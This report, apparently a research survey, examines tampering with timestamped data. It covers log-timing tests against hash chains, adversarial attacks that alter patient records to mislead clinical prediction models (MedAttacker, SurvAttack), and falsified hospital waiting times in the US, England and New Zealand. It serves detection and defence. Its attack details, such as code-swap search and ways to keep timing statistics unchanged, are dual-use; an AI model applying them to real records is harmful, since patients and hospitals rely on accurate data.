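The squared-gap test detects large shifts much better than small ones. If an attacker moves the third event in the five-gap example from 6.5 to 6.4 hours, ψ rises only from 1.27 to 1.33. In a sequence of 100 events, the same move would change ψ by about 0.003, while ψ for normal sequences of that length typically differs from its average by about 0.28. The test would therefore almost never catch a single shift of six minutes. An attacker who moved several events could also keep ψ unchanged by making some gaps more equal and others less equal.

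Tests that use only event times cannot detect some changes. If events occur independently at a constant average rate, moving each one by an independent random amount produces another sequence with the same statistical properties, apart from effects at the two ends. A test can detect such shifts only if they disturb a pattern in the normal times, such as a fixed delay between a request and its answer.

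Deletions can also be hard to detect with a statistical test. The model calculates the intensity from the altered log, so if an intruder deletes an entire burst, including the event that started it, the model no longer predicts a burst there. In a Hawkes process, bursts started by different spontaneous events are independent, so a log with one burst removed looks like an ordinary log from a slightly quieter period. Deleting every trace of one session would have much the same effect.

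| Manipulation | Hash chain, latest hash held elsewhere | Test with squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one sealed entry by six minutes | Detects it | Almost certainly misses it |
| Deleting a whole burst after sealing | Detects it | Probably misses it |
| Deleting a whole burst before sealing | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Setting back the clock of one source | Misses it | May detect it if the model links the sources |

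The second column follows from how hash chains work. The third is a prediction from the calculations above, though one simulation by Shchur and colleagues supports its last row. In that simulation, every event of one type triggered an event of another type about one time unit later. The researchers lengthened the average delay by up to half a unit, and the test with squared gaps detected this well. A wrong clock on the second source would have a similar effect. However, the simulation changed every delay, and an attacker might need to change only one.

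The experiments also didn't include an attacker who tried to pass the test. The test might detect PERMTPP's altered sequences, but an attacker could add ψ to the quantities that PERMTPP minimises, and it is unknown whether the test would still detect the changes. This experiment would be useful and fairly easy to run, since both methods already exist.

For now, a company has better reason to seal its logs quickly than to rely on timing tests. Comparing separate records of the same event may also help. To avoid detection, an intruder who changes a login time on one server would also have to change it in the network logs and those of every other system the login touched.

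### Government guidance on event logging

In August 2024, Australia's Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries published joint guidance, *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*. It recommends collecting logs centrally, restricting who may change or delete them, and using cryptographic checks on logs in transit and in storage. It does not prescribe a design for those checks, such as a chain or a tree.

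The guidance recommends one trustworthy time source for timestamps on all systems, with others as a backup. Entries should use the same date format, preferably in Coordinated Universal Time with millisecond precision. This makes logs from several sources easier to merge, and a source with a wrong clock should stand out sooner.

The agencies warn that default retention periods are often too short, because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an intrusion. In a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, the White House told US federal agencies to keep most logs readily accessible for 12 months and archived for another 18.

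Many organisations fall well short of this. Mandiant describes some that keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and reports that even 360 days would not cover the average campaign with BRICKSTORM, a program used for long-term spying. It recommends keeping records of administrators' actions for at least a year, security events for at least 90 days and background information for at least 30 days. An intruder who stays hidden for longer than the logs are kept doesn't need to tamper with the early entries, because the organisation will already have deleted them.

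## Changed entries in patient records

Far more people have a legitimate reason to write in a patient record than in a server log, and hospitals keep the records much longer than most companies keep logs. The time of a blood test is informative as well as the result, because it shows when a doctor thought the test was necessary. Someone who changes only the time could therefore mislead a model even if every result in the record is correct.

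### What the time of a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared these two kinds of information for 272 common laboratory tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each patient and type of test, they picked one test at random, then predicted whether the patient's record would show them alive three years later.

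Both sets of models used the patient's age, sex and race. One set also used the test results and whether the laboratory had marked them as too high or too low. The other added only the timing of the tests: the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same type.

The researchers could compare pairs of consecutive tests for 210 of the test types. For 36 of these, neither the results nor the timing improved the prediction. Timing predicted better than the results for 118 of the other 174, or 68 percent (56 percent of all 210). For 76 types, the best single predictor was the time between the two tests. For 56 it was the result, and for 47 it was the hour.

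White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be.

| When the test took place | Result | Alive after three years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4 |
| 4 p.m. | Too low | 93.0 |
| 4 p.m. | Too high | 91.4 |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9 |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too low | 97.4 |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too high | 95.3 |

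Doctors rarely order a test at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about a patient, and most patients tested then are already in hospital. The hour of a test can therefore be a sign of illness, even though testing at that hour does no harm. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes the same tendency in cancer care, where sicker patients are tested more often.

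A model that has learned this pattern would probably rate a patient as sicker if someone changed the time of a normal test from 4 p.m. to 4 a.m. Agniel and colleagues didn't try this. They deliberately kept their models simple, and timing might add less to a model that includes the patient's diagnoses and medication. They cite an earlier study in which the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value, so an attacker might achieve more by changing the times of laboratory tests than the dates of diagnoses.

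### Models that read whole medical histories

Newer models process a patient's whole history as a sequence of timed events. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) present Delphi-2M, a small model based on the architecture of the language model GPT-2. They trained it on the first diagnoses of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank. It uses earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol consumption to forecast 1,256 diagnoses and death.

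After each entry, the model gives every possible next entry j a score sⱼ and turns it into a daily rate:

λⱼ = exp(sⱼ)

The rates determine both what comes next and when:

P(next entry is j) = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ

P(no entry within t days) = exp(−t · Σ λᵢ)

Suppose the rates add up to 0.5 per year, of which type 2 diabetes accounts for 0.02. The average wait for the next entry is then two years, and there is a 4 percent chance that it will be diabetes.

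During training, the model is penalised for the diagnosis and for the waiting time. If T is the actual wait, the two penalties add up to

−log λⱼ + T · Σ λᵢ

This is the negative log-likelihood of a marked temporal point process whose intensity stays constant between entries. Disease risks change with age, so Shmatko and colleagues inserted artificial "no event" entries, one every five years on average, at which the model updates its rates.

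Delphi-2M ranked patients by their risk of a given disease with an average ROC AUC of 0.76, or 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. A single blood value, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than the model did.

The model receives the patient's age in days at each diagnosis, so a false date changes its input. The effect on the forecast should depend on the disease. In the model, blood poisoning raises the risk of death sharply but briefly, while the effect of cancer lasts for years. Dating a recent case of blood poisoning five years too early would remove most of its effect on the forecast, but the same change to a cancer diagnosis would remove less.

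Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how the UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants have no hospital records in the database, so the model predicts diseases that appear only in hospital records at ten times the rate, on average, for people who already have another hospital entry. One false hospital diagnosis might therefore raise the forecasts for many unrelated diseases, though the researchers didn't test this.

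*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes a much larger project, with models trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. The records come from Epic, a US company that supplies patient record software. Epic first called the models Comet and now calls them Curiosity. They matched or beat most specialised models in 78 early evaluations, according to *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* in Becker's Hospital Review.

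Delphi-2M is a research model, and Shmatko and colleagues discuss its use in medical decisions as a future possibility that would need regulation. Curiosity is closer to clinical use. Becker's Hospital Review reported that researchers at participating health systems would get access from February 2026. Epic's *Comet, a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights* promises a separate evaluation for each purpose before the models enter daily work. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* still describes uses such as diagnosis and chronic disease care as plans.

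### Searching for sensitive measurements

Published attacks on health models predate these large models. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) looked for the measurements where a small error would do the most damage, so that clinicians could check them more carefully.

The study used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. Each record is a grid of 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. An LSTM predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, with a ROC AUC of 0.91.

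In each step, the white-box attack follows the gradient towards the opposite prediction, then cancels changes too small to be worthwhile. A penalty on the total change keeps the number of altered values low. There is no fixed limit on the changes, so the researchers tried penalties of different strengths and chose the one that best balanced making few changes with keeping them small.

Changing 3 percent of the grid, about 27 of 912 values, was enough to make the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. No value changed by more than 15 percent of its range, which would be 15 beats per minute if heart rates ranged from 40 to 140. It was harder to cause the more dangerous error of making a dying patient appear likely to survive.

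The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. Sodium was the most sensitive measurement when the attack changed the prediction from "survives" to "dies", and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was the most sensitive in the other direction.

Sun and colleagues set no strict limits on what counts as a plausible change. They also filled gaps in the grid with the patient's average, so many cells don't contain real measurements. Some of the 27 changes may therefore alter values that nobody measured, and in those cases an attacker with access to the record would have no entry to edit.

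They also suggest using the sensitivity scores to decide how often to repeat expensive tests. But if the hospital changes how often it tests patients, it also changes the pattern that Agniel and colleagues found so informative, and a model trained on the old pattern might become less accurate.

### Swapping codes in insurance claims

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that predicted heart failure, kidney disease or dementia, without access to the models' parameters. The data came from health insurance claims, with about 40 visits per patient and four or five diagnosis codes per visit.

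MedAttacker first measures how much each visit contributes to the prediction. If the risk score is 0.50 after four visits and 0.65 after five, the fifth visit contributes 0.15. MedAttacker then removes each code in turn and measures how much the score changes. These measurements set the starting probabilities for choosing a visit and a code. It tries many combinations and uses reinforcement learning to favour those that change the score most.

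At each chosen place in the record, the attack tests up to ten substitute codes from the same disease category as the original and keeps the most effective one. Sharing a category is the only check on whether a substitute is plausible. In the main experiment, the attacker could swap five codes within 20 visits.

The table shows the percentage of all test patients whose prediction changed from correct to wrong. The researchers adapted PWWS, an attack on text classifiers, for comparison.

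| Disease | HiTANet | Retain | SAnD | Average | Average with PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.05 | 8.98 | 3.46 | 11.83 | 10.52 |
| Kidney disease | 21.89 | 8.84 | 12.93 | 14.55 | 14.33 |
| Dementia | 26.83 | 14.68 | 4.40 | 15.30 | 14.91 |

Random swaps changed only about 1 percent of predictions, so the choice of codes mattered. But MedAttacker's average advantage over PWWS was small, at fewer than four patients out of 1,686 for kidney disease.

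Of the three models, HiTANet was the easiest to fool. It also makes the most use of time information, but three models are too few to show that this is the cause, since they differ in other ways.

Giving the attacker access to more of the record helped about as much as allowing more swaps. In attacks on HiTANet's heart failure predictions, raising the limit from five swaps to 15 increased the success rate from 23 to 31 percent. Keeping the limit at five but giving access to 40 visits instead of 20 also increased it to 31 percent.

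In one example, three swaps lowered a patient's risk score for heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them replaced lower back pain with a neck complaint. The two codes belong to the same category, but there is no obvious medical reason why this change should lower the risk of heart failure, so the result reflects a weakness in the model as much as the effectiveness of the attack.

The attacker needs the model's exact risk score after every trial. The paper lists a setting of 500 without explaining it. If this is the number of learning rounds, attacking one patient's record could take up to 25,000 queries, which a company offering the model as an online service could notice or block.

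### Reversing the order of urgency

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks survival models, which predict the time until an event, in this case acute kidney injury. A hospital could use such a model to decide which patients to treat first.

The data covered 77,809 patients of a university medical center from 2009 to 2021, with an average of five visits and 66 codes each. Of these patients, 16 percent had a recorded kidney injury. The others are censored, meaning the researchers know only that no injury occurred while they had data on the patient.

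The main measure is the concordance index, or c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. If one patient had a kidney injury after two years and another was still free of it after three, the model should predict a shorter time for the first. If the second patient's data ended after one year, the correct order is unknown and the pair doesn't count.

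SurvAttack can remove, add or replace a code. It looks for new codes among the close relatives of an existing code in a medical ontology, a tree that groups related diseases or drugs. A relative qualifies only if it often appears alongside the original code, with a threshold of 0.75. This rules out combinations such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are close relatives but rarely occur together.

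The attack ranks the possible changes by

h = ΔF · exp(λ · similarity)

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time, and λ here is a weight, not an intensity. A neural network calculates the similarity between the original and altered records. With λ = 10, a change that moves the prediction by 0.5 and leaves a similarity of 0.99 ranks above one that moves it by 0.8 and leaves 0.90. The attack carries out the highest-ranked changes first and stops when it reaches its goal or the similarity would fall below 0.90.

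To disrupt the whole ranking, the attack shortens the predicted times of the censored patients and lengthens those of the patients who had a kidney injury. It also tries to reverse the order within the second group. (The paper describes processing this group from the shortest to the longest true time, but that would put them in the correct order. The attack has to start with the longest.)

| Model | C-index, all patients | After the attack | C-index, only patients with kidney injury | After the attack |
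|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The column headings for the last two models in the paper's table appear to be in the wrong order. This report uses the order that matches the other two models and the drop of 56.47 that the paper's text gives for N-MTLR. The paper calls this drop a percentage, but it is the difference between the c-index values 0.6242 and 0.0595, multiplied by 100. The relative drop is about 90 percent.

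A c-index of 0.06 means the model puts almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. The attack can do this only because it uses information about who later had a kidney injury. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that an attacker might know which patients are urgent from an early medical assessment or an earlier accurate forecast. Either would be less reliable than the true outcomes the experiment used.

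Among patients who had a kidney injury, the models' ranking was only slightly better than chance even before the attack, and somewhat worse than chance afterwards. The researchers consider this group the closest to a real hospital, where the attacker knows which patients are more urgent.

The plausibility test is also loose. In the paper's case study, the attack changed 11 of the 44 codes in a record, which shortened the predicted time from 6.0 to 4.3, and the similarity was still 0.96. Heart attack was the diagnosis SurvAttack added most often, in 12.4 percent of attacks. A doctor would expect the record of a heart attack to include an electrocardiogram, blood tests and treatment, so the code alone would look strange to anyone who read the full record. The paper doesn't report any review of the altered records by doctors.

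### None of the attacks changes a time

Sun and colleagues change values on a fixed hourly grid. MedAttacker swaps codes within a visit, and SurvAttack adds, removes or replaces codes in existing visits. All three leave visit dates and measurement times unchanged. PERMTPP, which reorders events, does change times, but its Health dataset contains heart signals rather than diagnoses or prescriptions.

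Agniel and colleagues showed that timing can predict survival better than test results do, and the attack studies showed that changing a few values or codes can mislead a model. It is reasonable to infer that false times could mislead one too, but none of these experiments measures how many minutes or days off the times would have to be.

Both attacks on codes work best with access to the entire record. SurvAttack and the method of Sun and colleagues concentrated on the latest entries, and SurvAttack put 63 percent of its added codes into the fifth and last visit. A hospital with limited time for checks could sensibly start with recent entries.

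### Who would change a record, and why

Billing is the clearest motive for changing a record. Insurers often pay more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so a hospital or doctor can gain by recording a condition as worse than it is, a practice known as upcoding. Agniel and colleagues note that reimbursement rules may influence a billing code more than the reason for the visit does. They also cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. Some of those patients may really have been depressed, so the increase alone isn't evidence of fraud.

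Other people have different reasons for changing entries. The audit trail, which records who entered or changed what and when, would differ in each case.

| Who | What they might change | Possible gain | What the audit trail would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or billing staff | The diagnosis, when first entering it | Higher payment | An ordinary entry by an authorised user |
| Doctor or nurse | The time of a treatment, afterwards | Hiding a delay | The edit, its author and its time |
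| Patient | The symptoms they report | Faster treatment | An accurate entry of a false report |
| Intruder with a stolen password | Codes in many records | Disruption or extortion | Many edits under an employee's name |

Hospital staff have also falsified waiting times to meet targets, even when there was no model to deceive. The people with the best access to a record therefore have motives to change it that long predate forecasting models.

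In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. These logs are most useful for detecting later edits. Like hash chains, they are much less useful against upcoding, because the entry is false from the start and comes from someone authorized to make it.

The attack in *SurvAttack* would be particularly conspicuous because it targets 3,549 patients to reverse the ranking. The computation would take about 18 hours at the reported 18 seconds per patient, but someone would then have to make thousands of unexplained edits in the hospital's system. An attacker who wants one patient treated sooner needs to change only that patient's record, which is easier to hide.

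An attacker could avoid the hospital's audit trail by altering a supplier's copy of the data, but comparing the copy with the original record would expose the changes.

Upcoding can also unintentionally poison training data. Suppose 100 patients have heart failure and 20 of them die within a year. If a hospital adds the heart failure code to 50 healthier patients, two of whom die in that year, a model trained on these records would learn a death rate of 22 in 150, or about 15 percent, instead of 20 percent. It would then underestimate the risk for patients who do have heart failure. The insurance claims that Ye and colleagues used are billing records, so a model trained on such data could have this error.

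### Defences and tests

None of the three attack studies tests a defence. Ye and colleagues recommend restricting access to patient records. They also recommend building models on the transformer design, because SAnD, which uses it, resisted most attacks on heart failure and dementia predictions. Their kidney disease results weaken this second recommendation, since MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD in 12.93 percent of cases, compared with 8.84 percent for Retain, a recurrent network.

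There is better evidence for limiting access, since attackers did considerably better with access to 40 visits than with access to 20. But the doctors and billing staff with the strongest motives to change records need access to do their work. Showing users a broad risk category instead of an exact score would make it harder for attackers to search for effective changes, though it might also make the forecast less useful.

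Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M, one of the newer models, on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it or using data on smoking, alcohol or body mass. The average ROC AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on the UK Biobank. This is good evidence that the model works on another country's records and with some information missing, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to deliberately misleading entries. The 78 early evaluations of Epic's models, as Becker's Hospital Review describes them, don't show how those models would respond to such entries either.

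Agniel and colleagues suggest that administrators could look for clinicians or practices that order tests in unusual patterns. The same check could reveal false times, for instance if one ward suddenly recorded many routine tests at 4 a.m. It would also flag wards with unusually sick patients, so someone would have to look into each case.

Blood tests, like logins, can be checked by comparing separate records of the same event. A test should have an order, a sample and a result from the laboratory's machine, each with its own time. A diagnosis is easier to fake because it may rest on one doctor's judgement.

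All three attack studies used stored data and models that the researchers had trained themselves, so none documents an attack on a model in clinical use. Such an attack could have happened without becoming publicly known, because a hospital would have to notice that a forecast was wrong, trace the error to a changed entry and then make the case public.

Developers could test the effect of false times on stored records rather than a live system. They could change the times of laboratory tests, leave the results as they are, and measure how much the forecasts change. Agniel and colleagues offer their data to other researchers on request, so a first test could use their white blood cell counts.

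## Falsified waiting times in hospitals

Governments in several countries have judged hospitals by their waiting times but left it to the hospitals' own staff to record them.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. In 2014 its Office of Inspector General, which investigates misconduct in the department, examined the VA hospital and clinics in Phoenix, Arizona. VA's goal was to see patients within 14 days.

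### One appointment, several waiting times

For established patients, VA counted the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. For new patients, it started counting when a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list.

Suppose a veteran calls on 3 March and wants to be seen that day, but the first free slot is on 28 April, so the real wait is 56 days. The table shows the wait that VA would record.

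| What the scheduler does | Established patient | New patient |
|---|---|---|
| Enters everything correctly on 3 March | 56 | 56 |
| Enters 28 April as the desired date | 0 | 56 |
| Keeps a printout of the request and creates the appointment on 14 April | 56 | 14 |
| Overwrites the appointment on 21 April with a new one for the same slot | 0 | 7 |

Overwriting an appointment resets its creation date to the day of the new entry, and the scheduler enters the appointment date as the desired date. The software cancelled the old appointment without recording a cancellation.

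The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes how common these methods were in Phoenix. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they based the desired date on the available slots. Eleven of 34 said they "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or were instructed to, and seven of them described overwriting. Of 55 staff asked about printouts, 28 had made or received them. One scheduler collected them for two to three months.

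A chained hash would preserve a false desired date just as it would a true one. The printouts hid waiting time without making the creation date false. In the example, the scheduler did create the appointment on 14 April, but the software has no record of the six weeks before it.

### Reported and actual waits

Investigators searched the records of 226 randomly sampled new patients for the earliest sign that each wanted care. The first two rows below come from the interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). The other two come from further samples in the final report.

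| Primary care in Phoenix | Reported | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days, fiscal year 2013 | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

Most of the error for new patients came from delays before anyone created the appointment. The error in the last row came mostly from wrong desired dates. At least a quarter of the 226 patients received some care in Phoenix, for example in the emergency department, so patients did not always go 115 days without treatment.

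These samples include only patients who eventually had an appointment. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the electronic waiting list for primary care. The interim report identified another 1,700 who were waiting but not on the list, and by August that number had risen to over 3,500. VA had not started counting these veterans' waits. It contacted the first 1,700 and scheduled appointments for the 1,035 who asked for one (VA, 2014).

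Some of the wrong figures were accidental. VA's national data showed fewer than 300 veterans on the Phoenix list because of a data entry problem, which technicians fixed the day after Phoenix reported it.

### Did veterans die because of the delays?

A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments. Investigators found 40 who had died while on the electronic waiting list between April 2013 and April 2014. But a veteran could have been seeing a VA heart specialist while waiting for a primary care doctor, so a death on the list doesn't prove that the delay caused it.

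The investigators therefore examined the records of 3,409 patients. They found 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. Another 17 patients had received deficient care for reasons unrelated to scheduling, and 14 of them had died. The investigators were "unable to conclusively assert" that the lack of timely care caused the deaths, but they didn't conclude that the delays were harmless.

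### How the manipulation came to light

The VA Office of Inspector General had already published 18 reports on scheduling problems and long waits since 2005, and a 2010 VA memorandum had described many of the same methods. Yet in 2013 a senior VA official waived the annual requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the scheduling rules.

The large inquiry began with complaints to the Inspector General's hotline and expanded after a congressional hearing in April 2014. The main complainants were two Phoenix doctors, one of them retired. By August, investigators had opened cases at 93 sites and confirmed that manipulation was widespread.

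The Phoenix director had cited shorter waits in her self-assessment and received a pay rise and an award of $8,495. The VA withdrew both, and its acting head removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

VA also switched on an audit trail in its scheduling software, which had not been recording certain changes. The audit trail soon helped to explain why dead veterans had reappeared on the Phoenix waiting list. An employee had thought that colleagues might have altered the entries. Investigators could check seven of the nine records, and in all seven an automatic routine had deleted the note of the death because nobody had entered a date of death elsewhere.

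An audit trail would expose overwritten appointments, but not printouts kept in a drawer or a desired date that was false when first entered. The VA Office of Inspector General also recommended routine checks of scheduling accuracy in Phoenix, and VA agreed to introduce them.

### The spike at four hours in England

In 2004, the government began requiring hospitals in England to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95 percent in 2010. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, England as a whole missed the lower target from July 2015 onwards.

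Researchers have studied the recorded times since at least 2005, when Locker and Mason published *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* shows national data for 2007–08 in which departures cluster just before the four-hour limit, a pattern statisticians call heaping. Some hospitals had no last-minute rush because they dealt with most patients quickly.

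Recorded waiting times can heap just below the limit because staff treat patients faster as the limit approaches, admit them to a ward earlier than they otherwise would, or record a departure before the patient has left. All three produce the same spike, so heaping alone doesn't prove that anyone falsified a time.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tried to separate these explanations using 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They grouped the visits by length of stay into ten-minute intervals and fitted a smooth curve to the stays shorter than 180 or longer than 400 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how many stays of each length in between there would have been without the target, requiring the number of extra departures before four hours to equal the number missing afterwards.

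By this estimate, the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who left before the limit but would otherwise have left after it. Hospitals also admitted more patients. These additional admissions used few resources, so hospitals probably made many of them only to end the measured stay.

Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among affected patients. Both this reduction and the time saved varied with the severity of the illness. The reduction in deaths did not vary with how full the wards were, which mainly influenced the number of admissions. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), gives the same estimates for time and mortality.

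Researchers looked for false entries by examining the last digit of each length of stay in minutes. Without manipulation, each digit from 0 to 9 should occur about equally often. The deviations suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of records, which could still be up to 247,000 visits. The test would also miss false times if a clerk had varied their last digits.

Gruber and colleagues add that hospitals paid $300 for each late patient in weeks when they missed the target, and that 23 percent of hospitals missed it by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If falsifying times had been easy, those hospitals could have avoided the fines. This is a good argument against large-scale falsification, but it doesn't rule out occasional false entries.

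Deaths in the emergency department provide more direct evidence. CHKS, a company that analyses hospital data, counted over 300 deaths recorded in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. A target should not affect when patients die, so the company suspects that something else influenced the recording. Staff may have recorded when they moved the body rather than when the patient died. Even if all 300 times were false, they would be a tiny share of all visits, so this finding is compatible with the estimate of less than 1 percent.

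### What staff said in New Zealand

New Zealand introduced a similar six-hour target in 2009. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, combined recorded times from four hospitals with 68 interviews. The interviewer had not asked about manipulation, but staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. A nurse manager or doctor might still be waiting for an attendant to take the patient to a ward when the screen already showed an empty place.

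The researchers looked at stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes. If the last digits were evenly distributed, 10 percent of these would be exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay within the limit. At one hospital, the share peaked at 24 percent in 2011. If false entries alone explained this, about 16 in every 100 records in that range would be false. The true number may be lower, because staff really rushing to meet the target would also lead to more departures in the 360th minute than in the minutes after it.

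Hospitals could also meet the target while recording accurate times. They moved patients to short-stay units, where their time no longer counted toward the limit. One hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to such a unit but still counted them as emergency visits. In 2012, 24 percent of its recorded emergency stays lasted less than 15 minutes. The hospital could therefore reach 95 percent overall with only about 93.4 percent of its other patients leaving within six hours.

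Manipulation increased after the target had brought real improvements. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute it mainly to pressure and decisions from senior managers, and note that nobody independently checked the times. They recommend independent checks and monitoring of the last digits and the spikes.

### What a model would learn from such records

None of these investigations trained a forecasting model on the falsified times, so the effects on a model are mostly inferred. Those effects could be serious, because the timing of care can strongly predict survival, as it did with the blood tests in Boston.

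Heaping would distort the conditional intensity of departures. Suppose 100 patients are still in an emergency department after 230 minutes. Fifteen leave in the next ten minutes, but staff record 40 departures. A point process trained on these records would learn an intensity about three times too high just before the limit. A hospital that used it to forecast free places would count on 25 that were still occupied. If 40 patients really had left, the model should learn the spike, but the timestamps alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

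A forecasting model trained on VA's understated figures for the 226 Phoenix patients would predict an average wait of about 24 days instead of 115. Testing the model on other records from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because those records would also have late starting dates.

*New Zealand's emergency department target* measures the understatement by comparing reported stays with total stays, which include time in short-stay units. Reported stays kept getting shorter in 2011 and 2012, but total stays had stopped getting shorter in 2010. A model trained on the reported stays would learn a trend that mostly reflects where patients waited.

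False times could also weaken or reverse the measured link between delay and harm. In this invented example, 1,000 patients stay three to four hours and another 1,000 stay four to five hours. Staff then record 400 of the second group as having left within four hours. The table gives the share of patients in each recorded group who die within 30 days.

| Records | Three to four hours | Four to five hours |
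|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 400 typical late patients moved | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 400 sicker late patients moved, 13% of whom die | 9.4% | 8.0% |

In the last row, a model would learn that longer stays are safer. This case is plausible because clock-stopping often involved patients waiting for a ward bed, who tend to be sicker. In the English data, 5 percent of admitted patients died within 30 days, versus 2 percent of all emergency patients.

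Researchers use recorded times to estimate the harm from delays. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a study of five million UK hospital admissions between 2016 and 2018, which found one additional death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used this result to argue against plans to abolish the four-hour target. If staff had recorded some long waits as shorter than four hours, the comparison group would include patients harmed by delay, and the study would probably underestimate the harm.

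Before training a model on emergency department waiting times, a developer could compare each patient's recorded departure from the department with their arrival on the ward. A staff member at one New Zealand hospital described a "black hole" between the two, in which patients had disappeared from the screen but not yet reached the ward. Unusually long gaps for patients recorded as leaving just before the six-hour limit would suggest that staff had recorded their departures early.
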